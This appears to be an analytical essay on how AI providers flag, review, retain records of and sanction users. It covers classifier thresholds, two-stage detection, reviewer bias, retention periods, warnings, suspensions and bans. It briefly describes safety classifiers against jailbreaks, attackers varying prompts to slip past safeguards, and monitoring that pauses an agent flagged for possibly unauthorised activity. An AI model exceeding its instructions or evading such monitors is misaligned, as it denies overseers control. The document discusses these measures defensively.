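Now suppose the classifier looks for people building a weapon that could do $10 billion of damage, and that leaving such a person's account open raises the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of leaving it open is $1 million. The threshold falls to 500 ÷ 1,000,500, or about 0.05%, so a ban would be worthwhile even if 1,999 out of every 2,000 banned users were innocent.

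A flag can fail to meet even this threshold, because people who build such weapons are extremely rare. If there were one among the 10 million accounts, the classifier would probably flag that person and about 10,000 innocent users. Each flagged user would have roughly a 0.01% chance of being guilty, well below the 0.05% threshold.

Someone who favours strict enforcement can fairly object that a wrongful ban and a missed attack are different kinds of harm. A person who loses a chatbot account can usually find another chatbot, but nobody can compensate people who have been killed. If a provider waits until it is nearly certain that a user is building a weapon, it may act too late to prevent an attack.

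An accused user can reply that a provider could justify almost any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. If 1 in 10,000 accounts is guilty and C_FN is above about $5 million, the formula favours banning every account on the service, flagged or not. The provider also chooses the numbers and may be tempted to value a wrongful ban at the $20 a month it loses in fees, ignoring what the customer loses.

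I think both objections are right, and the absurd result has a simple cause: the formula compares a ban only with doing nothing.

Suppose blocking answers about the weapon would prevent 90% of the expected harm and cost an innocent user only $5 in wasted time. A ban would prevent a further $100,000 of expected harm and cost an innocent user a further $495. The threshold for banning the user instead of just blocking the answers is therefore about 0.5%, ten times as high as before.

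The formula also sets the threshold too low if C_FN includes harm that a ban would not stop. If a spammer opens a new account the same afternoon, the ban may prevent $5 of damage instead of $50, and the threshold rises to 99%. The threshold also rises for a weapon builder who can switch to an equally helpful open-weight model.

To get the probability of guilt for the formula, a provider has to check what share of users with similar classifier scores turned out to be guilty. The woman who asked about her father's heart tablets scored 0.86 for violence, but this doesn't mean that 86% of people with her score are planning a murder. The provider has to repeat the check when its users or its classifier change.

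Developers often set a threshold by weighting each kind of error instead of estimating its cost in dollars. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Google's probes by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, and gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic unrelated to security. This weighting protects the largest group of users, but it may do less for security professionals, whose harmless requests look more like attacks.

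### Why a ban needs better evidence than a block

An error rate that is acceptable for blocking answers can be far too high for bans. If a provider wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent messages, a user who sends 2,000 of them a year can expect about one blocked answer, which might delay her by a minute. If every flag led to a ban, she would more likely than not lose her account within the year.

The cost formula gives the same result. Suppose that blocking one spam message prevents $5 of damage, and that a mistaken block wastes 25 cents' worth of an innocent user's time. The threshold for a block is then about 5%, compared with 91% for a ban, so a flag with a 9% chance of being right justifies the block but not the ban.

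Sending a flag to a reviewer can also make sense at low precision. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,949 flagged accounts in the first example would take about 1,825 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large company can easily afford that to find 950 misusers, but the reviewer would also read the private conversations of 9,999 innocent people.

Reviewing every flagged message is much harder. If each of the 10 million users sent 2,000 messages a year, a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 10 million flags. The provider would have to group them by account and use software to dismiss most of them before people reviewed the rest.

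### How a second stage raises precision

Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier re-examines the 10,949 flagged accounts and confirms 90% of the misusers but only 1% of the innocent users, leaving 855 correct flags and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 9% to 90%, just short of the precision needed for a ban in the spam example. But the provider misses another 95 misusers, and the second stage cannot catch the 50 that the first one never flagged.

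Anthropic uses two stages to block answers. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a probe that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. In the test on real queries, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system refused 0.05%. If the provider had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries. The probe can be wrong this often because its mistakes usually just use a little extra computing time and the user never notices them.

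Kramár and colleagues at Google let the probe decide alone when its score is very high or very low, and send the cases in between to a language model. With the language model handling about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the margin of error was wide. This is a reasonable way to save money when deciding on blocks. It would be risky for bans, because a specialist's harmless work may produce a very high score, and those scores get no second check.

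A second stage helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example, if it wrongly confirmed 30% of the flagged innocent users instead of 1%, about 3,000 of them would still be flagged and precision would be only 22%. A provider has to measure the second stage's errors on users the first stage has flagged, because they are harder to judge than the average user.

Combining different kinds of classifiers may reduce the overlap in their mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. But they measured agreement on attempted jailbreaks, so the finding is weaker evidence about mistakes on innocent messages.

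Giving the second stage information that the first one lacked also helps. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe systems in which small, fast models screen everything, language models take the ambiguous cases and people review what remains. Each stage has time to read more than the one before. Even a generally accurate second classifier might well repeat the first one's mistake if it were given only the question about the heart tablets, but it probably wouldn't if it were also given the previous message.

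## Reviewing flagged conversations and keeping records of them

A human reviewer can catch a mistaken flag before it leads to a sanction, but only if the provider sends the flag for review. Whatever the reviewer decides, the provider may keep the conversation and its classifier scores for years.

### Who reads a flagged conversation

In April 2026, OpenAI described how its trained staff review conversations flagged for possible violence. Reviewers work on secure systems that limit what they can see about the user. They refer cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

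The post gives the impression that a person reviews every flag, but the general moderation page that OpenAI updated six days later contains no such commitment. Someone flagged for fraud or spam therefore can't assume that a person will review their case.

Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers developers who use Gemini through its API, similarly allows authorised employees to assess flagged content and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. A project that keeps looking suspicious may also go to manual review. Google says its staff may also contact cloud customers to ask for clarification, in which case a toxicology laboratory could probably clear itself with one email.

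Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for businesses on a service called Foundry. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, the company may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and people join in "as necessary". A human reviewer needs a manager's approval to open the material and retrieves it one request at a time.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out controls for business customers who previously stored nothing and now want its strongest models. It says that no employee can read their stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after a conversation is flagged. A tamper-proof log records each access.

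Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 but does not disclose how many a person reviewed first. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for those six months. It seems unlikely that a person read a conversation before most of the bans, though many, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported country, probably did not require it.

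### When the provider's staff are not allowed to look

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. This protects trade secrets and medical records, but it means reviewers cannot read the conversation afterward.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an attempt to get round this, called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's own systems or are encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. The staff learn only an alert's category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

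A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI the conversations. An innocent company may therefore have to give up some privacy to clear its name. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals among the challenges they raise.

Anthropic's version has the customer review flagged conversations. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a person still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but that many regulated companies need that person to be one of their own staff. A bank's security team probably knows better than anyone at Anthropic why a colleague was writing fake phishing emails. But the colleague may prefer to have a stranger read the conversation, rather than someone who can influence their promotion.

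Microsoft lets approved customers switch off both storage and human review, though its software may still check their prompts as they arrive. If the software finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further restrictions. Opting out gives these customers more privacy, but it can also make decisions about their access depend more on automated checks.

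### How often reviewers are wrong

None of the four companies gives an error rate for its reviewers in these descriptions. TikTok's published figure for its automated moderation is only a rough guide. Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions.

This amounts to 24 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. But telling whether a video breaks a rule is probably easier than telling whether someone asking about poison means to use it. The figure also comes from TikTok itself, and its accuracy depends on the later checks. If the checkers saw the automated decision first, they may have agreed with it too readily.

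Psychologists call the tendency to defer to an automated system's judgment automation bias. A tired reviewer with 300 flags to clear has further reasons to agree with the classifier. Confirming a flag takes seconds, and her managers are more likely to hear about a threat she dismissed than about a harmless customer she helped to ban.

When most flags are wrong, even occasional deference to the classifier makes a reviewer's confirmations much less reliable. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, the classifier flagged 950 misusers and 9,999 innocent people. If a careful reviewer confirms 95% of the misusers and 2% of the innocent people, about 82% of the confirmed flags are correct. If she accepts one in five flags without reading the conversation, she confirms about 2,160 innocent users instead of 200, and only 30% of the confirmed flags are correct.

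A provider can test whether a reviewer is biased toward confirming flags by adding harmless conversations, falsely marked as flagged, to her queue and counting how many she confirms. It can also hide the classifier's score until she has recorded her decision. This probably reduces the bias without removing it, because she still knows that something triggered a flag.

Another check is to give the same case to two reviewers separately. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, however. If each confirmed 10% of flags at random, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly by both dismissing the flag. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

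kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agreed on 91% of cases, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa suggests that whether a user is punished depends on who reviews the case. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, because both may be following the same bad guideline or trusting the same score.

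### How long the records last

A flag can cause a company to keep a conversation longer, even if it leads to no sanction. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. But if its software flags a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limits for business customers.

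According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require it to keep them. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets no time limit for keeping content or accounts banned for breaking its rules, but says the company considers factors such as why it needs the data and how sensitive they are. For developers, OpenAI normally keeps prompts, answers and classifier results in the same log for up to 30 days.

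Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lets the company keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Google's cloud business now keeps flagged prompts for up to 90 days, compared with a limit of 30 days in 2025.

Microsoft's current description of Foundry does not give a retention limit in days. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) told a customer that the limit for OpenAI's models was 30 days.

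| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, OpenAI) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | No fixed limit after a ban | Not stated |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm | Same as the content |
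| Gemini app (Google) | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it | Not stated |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | 55 days | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models (Google) | Not logged for abuse checks | Up to 90 days | Not stated |
| Microsoft's OpenAI models (Singh) | Up to 30 days in 2025 | Up to 30 days in 2025 | Not stated |

Temporary chats are also subject to these checks. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps them for 72 hours and may have human reviewers read them to protect the public.

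Zero-retention contracts have exceptions too. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can have a record that a customer was flagged without keeping the conversation itself. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report such material. After written notice, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

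Anthropic does not normally offer zero retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' storage for the Fable and Mythos models. Eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption for Fable while the company introduces its new safeguards.

Google exempts cloud customers who have a Master Agreement from most human review by default, but not those who accepted its standard online terms. Ordinary ChatGPT users don't have a similar option, because zero data retention never applied to the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

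### How an old flag can count against someone

OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when it decides what action to take against a user. This is reasonable if the earlier violations were real, but a user with uncorrected false positives on record starts the next review at a disadvantage.

Suppose a reviewer would normally give an ambiguous question about explosives a 10% chance of being misuse. She then sees that the user was flagged last year and decides that this multiplies the odds of misuse by ten. The odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and the probability from 10% to 53%. But if the user is a mining engineer and the old flag came from an equally innocent question, the flag should have changed her estimate very little.

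The reviewer could find this out by reading the old conversation, if it still exists. Under Anthropic's limits, the company can keep a score for five years longer than the conversation. In the invented case of the woman who asked about her father's heart tablets, it could still have the violence score of 0.86 long after deleting the message about the double dose. Anthropic does not explain whether or how it uses old scores in later decisions.

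Software can also flag users themselves. Microsoft has offered developers a fully automated feature that calculates an abuse score for each of their users and ranks them. A developer who sees only a name near the top of the list may not check which messages led to the ranking.

Mistaken flags could also affect other users. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' policies, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training. A flagged conversation that a reviewer has correctly cleared is a valuable example of harmless speech. If the company trained a classifier on a harmless conversation still labelled as misuse, the classifier would learn to repeat the mistake.

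### What to show reviewers, and what to keep

More context helps a reviewer recognise an innocent explanation, but it also exposes more of the user's private life. A sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the flagged message and the exchange around it first, and to require a reason before she opens older conversations. The provider can log those reasons, much as Anthropic logs access. Before a ban, a reviewer should read at least the whole conversation, because a mistaken ban harms the user far more than a few extra minutes of reading inconvenience the reviewer.

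The best argument for keeping records is that some misuse, such as a distillation campaign, is invisible in a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also span many sessions and accounts. If the provider deletes each exchange immediately, it can't connect them.

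That argument supports keeping data for some time, but not necessarily for seven years. Anthropic considers 30 days of ordinary traffic enough to look for such patterns in its most capable models. A longer record may help recognise an offender who returns after a year, but a record of confirmed violations would do that without keeping every flag.

If most flags are wrong, storing flagged conversations for a long time mainly exposes innocent people. In the example with 10 million users, 91% of the people in an archive of flagged accounts would have done nothing wrong, and the archive would contain the conversations in which they sounded most alarming. A thief, a curious employee or a government with a court order might be more interested in that archive than in a random sample of conversations.

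Quick deletion can hurt an innocent user too. Some people banned by Anthropic say they have waited months for an answer to their appeals. If the provider had deleted the flagged conversation after 30 days, nobody could use it to show that the ban was a mistake. Providers should therefore keep the evidence behind a ban at least until the appeal period ends.

A provider has less reason to keep a flag against a user after a reviewer has dismissed it. Anthropic mentions no shorter retention period for dismissed flags, and its two-year and seven-year limits apply once its software has flagged a chat. A provider does need dismissed flags to measure its false-positive rate, and a note that a user is a toxicologist could spare her another review the next month. It can meet both needs by separating the old conversation from her account and leaving only the note that it cleared her. Google already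 disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers.

Most users cannot check whether a record of their flagged conversations exists. In the OpenAI forum thread *Data retention policy in chatgpt*, Sunny12 asked how long the company keeps flagged prompts after someone deletes an account. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the privacy policy gives no fixed period. Sunny12 then asked which of their own prompts had been flagged, which is not information the policy contains.

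Europeans may have a better chance of finding out. OpenAI recognises their right to access and correct their personal data, and a score attached to a named account plausibly counts as personal data. OpenAI does not specify whether it would include classifier scores in its response to an access request.

If users could see their flags, a misuser could rephrase a request until it was no longer flagged, and immediate, detailed scores would make this easy. A provider could instead wait a few months, then tell users that it had flagged a conversation, which broad rule was involved and whether a reviewer had dismissed the flag. This would give an attacker little help in evading the current classifier, and a wrongly flagged user, such as a mining engineer, could correct the record before the next flag.

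## Choosing between a block, a warning, a suspension and a ban

A provider that suspects a user of breaking a rule still has to decide how to respond. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, point out that research on online abuse has focused on detection and largely ignored this choice. They built a system for Meta that chooses between responses to scraping, the automated copying of data from a website. For each account, it predicts how much scraping and ordinary use would follow each possible response, then picks the response with the best balance.

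Compared with Meta's hand-written rules, the system cut scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measurable harm to ordinary users. These results differ so much that it's hard to predict what another company would gain. Meta can also count scraped pages, but a chatbot company can't easily find out whether a poisoner gave up after a refusal.

Even so, any provider can ask what each response would add to the next milder one.

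### Stopping an answer, a conversation or a task

A blocked answer is a minor inconvenience for an innocent user, but also for an abuser, who learns which wording to avoid. If he can try 40 versions in an afternoon without further consequences, he may work out from the blocks how to get through. A provider therefore has to notice repeated attempts, even if it treats each one mildly.

Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes hand a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A student asking how vaccines work may not notice the difference, but a biologist planning an experiment probably will. The switch makes sense only when the danger comes from the stronger model's ability. A weaker model may be unable to help design a pathogen, but it can still write a threatening letter. The provider should tell the user about the switch, even though this also alerts abusers, because an honest customer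 might otherwise rely on worse work without knowing it.

Ending a conversation stops a user who is talking the model into something over many messages, but an innocent user may have to explain her work again.

Anthropic also uses this measure on behalf of Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules, effective 12 November, on abusive behaviour towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the rules would apply only in extreme cases of repeated cruelty with "no discernible purpose". EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that ordinary frustration, pushback and research on models remain acceptable. Anthropic is examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration.

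*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic enforces the new rule mainly by ending the conversation, and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans. This seems proportionate. If the aim is to spare Claude, ending the conversation mostly achieves that, and no third party is in danger. Wrongly ending a conversation also does little harm, which matters because a playwright trying out a bully's lines could look pointlessly cruel. But Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as grounds for banning an account, so a persistent offender could presumably still lose access.

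A provider can also pause an AI agent during a long task. OpenAI does this with Astra when its monitoring software flags possibly unauthorised activity by the model. In ChatGPT and Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. For API customers, the task stops. A programmer at her desk might lose a minute, but a company that left an agent running overnight might not find out until morning that it had stopped just after midnight.

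Asking the user works here because the monitor is meant to detect a model that has exceeded its instructions. It would be useless if the provider suspected the user, since someone misusing the service would simply approve the action. In that case the provider has to decide for itself, preferably at a point where stopping won't leave an innocent customer with half her files moved.

### Stricter refusals for some accounts

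OpenAI refuses more cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and its monitoring now covers more context for these users. The added context should help it notice an attack in which each message looks harmless on its own.

For most people, a high rating would be much milder than a suspension, because they could still ask about taxes or holidays. But a security engineer might lose the help she pays for. She might not find out why, since a refusal caused by her rating could look the same as one anybody would get. OpenAI doesn't mention a way to contest a rating.

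Keeping the rating secret helps somewhat against an attacker, who might open a new account if he knew about it. But he can test for it fairly easily by asking the same questions from a second account, while an honest engineer has no reason to keep one. A fairer system would count only flags that a reviewer had confirmed, and let the rating expire after, say, six months without another confirmed flag. Trusted access could also exempt professionals who have proved what they do.

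### Identity and age checks

An identity check makes it harder to run a thousand accounts, because the operator needs a thousand phone numbers or documents. It does much less against someone who uses his own name and intends to harm one person. Most innocent users can pass in a few minutes, though they give up some privacy, but a person with no passport or no phone of her own may be unable to pass.

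Wilson and colleagues treat text-message codes and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, as "soft" responses that make false positives less harmful. Their results suggest that companies can overuse these checks. After they added a new measure of users' experience to the system, Meta's spending on text messages fell by 80% with no increase in scraping, so most of the messages had probably been unnecessary. They also saw signs that the system was too strict with people on the mobile website, where a similar change reduced the number of users who left by 68%.

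According to Sharma, Google plans to use text-message codes more widely so that more people can recover suspended accounts without help. This is a good use of a check because it lets locked-out users back in quickly. A check can also come just before a ban, as it did for the developer Noah.

An age check can have the same effect as a ban if the service has no version for minors. An adult Anthropic mistakes for a minor can lose all access to Claude until she proves her age. OpenAI accepts teenagers, so it could restrict some features while she completes the check.

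If an adults-only service with 10 million adult users mistakes 0.5% of them for minors, it locks out 50,000 people. The company may regard the age check as a small inconvenience if 90% of them prove their age within a day, but 5,000 adults are still locked out. Some may lack a suitable document, distrust the company that handles the check, or have missed the email. None of them has broken a rule, so an appeal form that asks about a violation may not fit their case.

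A provider can avoid much of this harm by offering users several ways to prove their age and leaving their accounts open for a few weeks while they do so. Some of the suspected users really are 14 and would keep their access during that time, but the provider could reduce the risk to them by switching off the most dangerous features first.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

A warning leaves the account working, so it prevents harm only if the user responds to it. It can also deter people who did nothing wrong. A nurse warned after asking harmless questions about overdoses may stop asking. Anthropic and OpenAI both let users contest a warning, which is sensible if a mistaken warning that isn't corrected could count against the user later.

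The available evidence comes from social networks and other online communities, not AI services. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the largest study, used data on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook automatically deleted a comment if a classifier for violence and incitement scored it above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold were nearly alike, so any difference in what their writers did next probably came from the deletion.

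First-time offenders also received a warning. Over the next week, Facebook hid or deleted about 0.12 fewer comments per warned user, a reduction of roughly half from the average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. This effect lasted at least 28 days. The warned users also wrote 4.6 fewer comments of any kind in the first week, but that effect faded within a month.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour when Facebook hid a comment without sending a warning. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. People have little reason to change if they don't know that anyone objected. This counts against using secret measures, such as a hidden risk rating, to improve a user's conduct.

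The Facebook result doesn't prove that the warning caused the effect, because Facebook deleted the comment at the same time. The study also measured good behaviour by counting comments that Facebook later hid or deleted, so a user who learned to disguise his threats would look as if he had reformed.

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings on their own in a randomised experiment on Twitter. The researchers warned people who had used hateful language that they could lose their accounts. *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the sample contained about 4,300 people, all of whom followed someone Twitter had suspended. A week later, warned users had reduced the share of their tweets containing hateful language by up to 10%, or by 15–20% if the warning was politely worded.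 The effect had disappeared after a month. The researchers sent the warnings themselves, and warnings from Twitter might have worked better.

Warnings can also reach people before they break a rule. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) tested this on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat app popular with teenage girls. A model picked out players whose behaviour suggested that they might commit or suffer violations related to sexual grooming. Over 138 days in 2022, the study compared a group of 12,842 of these players who received messages with a group of 12,844 who did not. The message told players that they played like people who had got into trouble, and reminded them not to share contact details, arrange meetings or send pictures of themselves.

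The messages reduced both violations and victimisation among women for 12 weeks but had little effect on men, which is discouraging because the model rated the men as more likely to offend. Players who received a message used the app about as often as those who didn't, so the messages don't seem to have driven innocent people away. Takano and colleagues sent potential offenders and potential victims the same message because they couldn't tell the two groups apart. An AI provider with an ambiguous flag could similarly state the relevant rule without accusing the user of breaking it.

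*Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines how people behave after moderators remove their posts, and finds that giving reasons helps when the rule is clear and the user can correct the problem. People who posted harmful content could be induced to stop, but rarely by the wording of the message alone. A clear explanation should therefore help a developer who shared an API key by mistake, but it probably won't be enough to stop a man who wants help stalking someone.

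### What a suspension adds

A timed suspension stops everything the user does on the service, so it protects other people while it lasts but also stops the user's honest work. The Belo case shows how much even 15 hours without access can harm a company. An innocent user is still better off suspended than banned, because her access returns even if nobody reads her appeal.

It is much less clear that suspensions improve behaviour more than warnings do. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that after Facebook stopped repeat offenders from posting for 24 hours, it hid or deleted an average of 0.28 fewer comments per person over 28 days. The reduction was 0.19 for first-time offenders, who received only the warning. The margins of error overlap heavily, and repeat offenders may respond differently anyway.

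Making a suspension longer may achieve little. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. Editors blocked for more than a day reoffended about as often as those blocked for a day or less. But 30% of the editors with longer blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. Moderators may have given longer blocks to worse offenders, which would make long blocks look less effective than they are.

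Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, while those who angrily questioned the block were more likely to. Editors were also less likely to reoffend if moderators shortened their blocks on appeal, even though the reduction was typically less than a day. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that feeling fairly treated matters more than the length of the punishment. But moderators may simply have been good at recognising people who would behave.

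These results only partly apply to chatbots. The Wikipedia study left out accounts created just to cause trouble. Many people who break rules on social media have lost their temper in front of an audience, while someone who asks a chatbot to write a fake invoice is usually alone and acting on a plan.

The best reason to suspend someone is to prevent harm while a reviewer investigates. Such a suspension should have a deadline. If the provider can't reach a decision within three days, for example, it should restore access unless the suspected harm is extreme. Without a deadline, a long review queue can turn a suspension into a ban before anyone has decided that the user did something wrong.

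### Warning first or banning immediately

The three companies describe their usual practice differently. According to Sharma, Google's standard approach is to warn users before disabling Gemini or Antigravity, and to leave their other services alone. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes are breaking its rules. OpenAI aims to ban users immediately where the offence merits it, and has "a zero-tolerance policy" towards using its tools to help commit violence. These policies may differ less in practice than they appear, because a standard approach leaves Google room for exceptions.

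Warnings make the most sense when many offenders didn't realise they were breaking a rule. A practitioner quoted in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said most violators are not repeat offenders and discouraged companies from assuming malice. Another wanted platforms to "crack down harder on repeat offenders". A provider can do both by starting with a mild penalty and making it harsher for each further offence. YouTube does this with a warning followed by "strikes", each of which temporarily restricts what a channel can post. It removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days.

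The case against a warning is that it alerts a professional abuser, who can then save his work, change his wording and prepare another account. Wilson and colleagues saw something similar at Meta, where scrapers learned to evade one response and the system began to use that response less. A warning that names the broad rule but not the message that triggered the flag reveals less, but it also makes it harder for an honest user to understand what she did.

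The choice between a warning and a ban depends on how many of the offenders would stop if warned and how much damage the others would do before the provider caught them again. Suppose 100 people have definitely broken a rule on bulk messages. If warned, 70 would stop, and the other 30, who are spammers, would each do another $50 of damage before being banned. Warning everyone would cost $1,500. If losing an account costs each of the 70 people $500, banning everyone would cost them $35,000. The two costs would be equal if each spammer did about $1,170 of further damage. A fraudster who empties pensioners' bank accounts could easily do more damage than that, so a provider would do better to ban proven fraudsters immediately.

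Warnings are a poor compromise when the suspected offence is very serious but the evidence is weak. OpenAI lists sexual content involving minors among the common reasons for a warning, but its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company bans accounts that try to make its models write sexual stories about children. The warnings may be for unclear cases, but in those cases a warning accuses an innocent user of something terrible and gives a guilty one time to destroy evidence. It would be better to block the content, say nothing about the account and have a reviewer promptly look at the conversation.

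### How far a ban should reach

A ban from one service is usually enough if the misuse took place only there. Someone who uses Gemini to write spam doesn't need to lose access to his family photographs in Google Photos. A wider ban makes sense if he also sends the spam from Gmail, because he has then misused both services.

A provider that bans a user's other accounts, as OpenAI may do, risks banning accounts that belong to someone else. A couple may share a computer and a bank card, and employees of one company may share an internet connection. If a provider is 95% sure that a user committed fraud and, separately, 80% sure that a second account belongs to the same user, it can be only 76% sure that banning the second account punishes the right person.

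The provider should require evidence about each account it closes. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can at least request a review. Suspending only the employee whose conversation triggered the flag would be fairer, unless the misuse clearly involves the organisation.

### Matching the response to the harm and the evidence

Severe harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, but mainly by blocking answers and reviewing the case faster. The table applies this to nine invented cases. Evidence is weak if it is only a flag that nobody has reviewed, moderate if a reviewer thinks misuse is likely but can still imagine an innocent explanation, and strong if a reviewer has read the whole conversation and found no plausible innocent explanation.

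The right penalty also depends on how the suspected misuse was detected. OpenAI uses both hash-matching and a classifier to find images of child sexual abuse. A classifier might wrongly flag a father's photograph of his daughter's rash, but the photograph shouldn't match the hash of a known illegal image. A hash match is therefore much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, though a reviewer should still confirm it before a ban.

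| What the provider has found | Harm if true | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user swears at the chatbot after it repeats a mistake | None | Strong | Do nothing |
| A user torments the chatbot for an hour for no apparent reason | Minor | Strong | End the conversation |
| A shopkeeper has sent 3,000 strangers adverts written by the chatbot | Minor | Strong | Warn her, then suspend her for a day if she continues |
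| A classifier flags a request to copy a bank's login page | Serious | Weak | Block the answer and review the conversation |
| The same user has copied three banks' login pages but says he tests their security | Serious | Moderate | Block similar requests and ask for proof of his job, but leave the rest of the account open |
| The same user has pasted in customers' stolen passwords and asked how to empty their accounts | Serious | Strong | Ban him from the service without a warning |
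| A classifier flags a chemistry student's question about nerve gas | Extreme | Weak | Block any dangerous details and review the conversation urgently, without warning her |
| The student has also asked how to release a gas in a crowded station, but says she is writing a thriller | Extreme | Moderate | Suspend her for up to three days while a specialist decides |
| A user has uploaded a known image of child sexual abuse and asked for a story about it | Extreme | Strong | Ban him immediately, along with any other accounts shown to be his |

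## Reporting users to the police

A ban ends a user's dealings with one company, but a report to the police can lead to a search of her home or an arrest, which the company can't undo if the report was wrong. It may still be right to report someone on evidence short of proof, because the police can find out things a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun.

American law requires AI companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. When a user seems likely to attack someone, the companies mostly decide for themselves whether to call the police.

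### Compulsory reports of child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online services to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). This non-profit organisation receives the reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad. Companies don't have to search for such material, but they risk a large fine if they knowingly fail to report it. The law also protects them from most lawsuits over the reports they make. A company that is unsure about an image therefore has good reason to report it.

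Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018, or 13%. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is more than eight times Anthropic's total, but the companies differ in how many users they have and what those users can upload or create, so the totals don't show that ChatGPT's users behave worse. Neither company says how many of its reports were mistaken.

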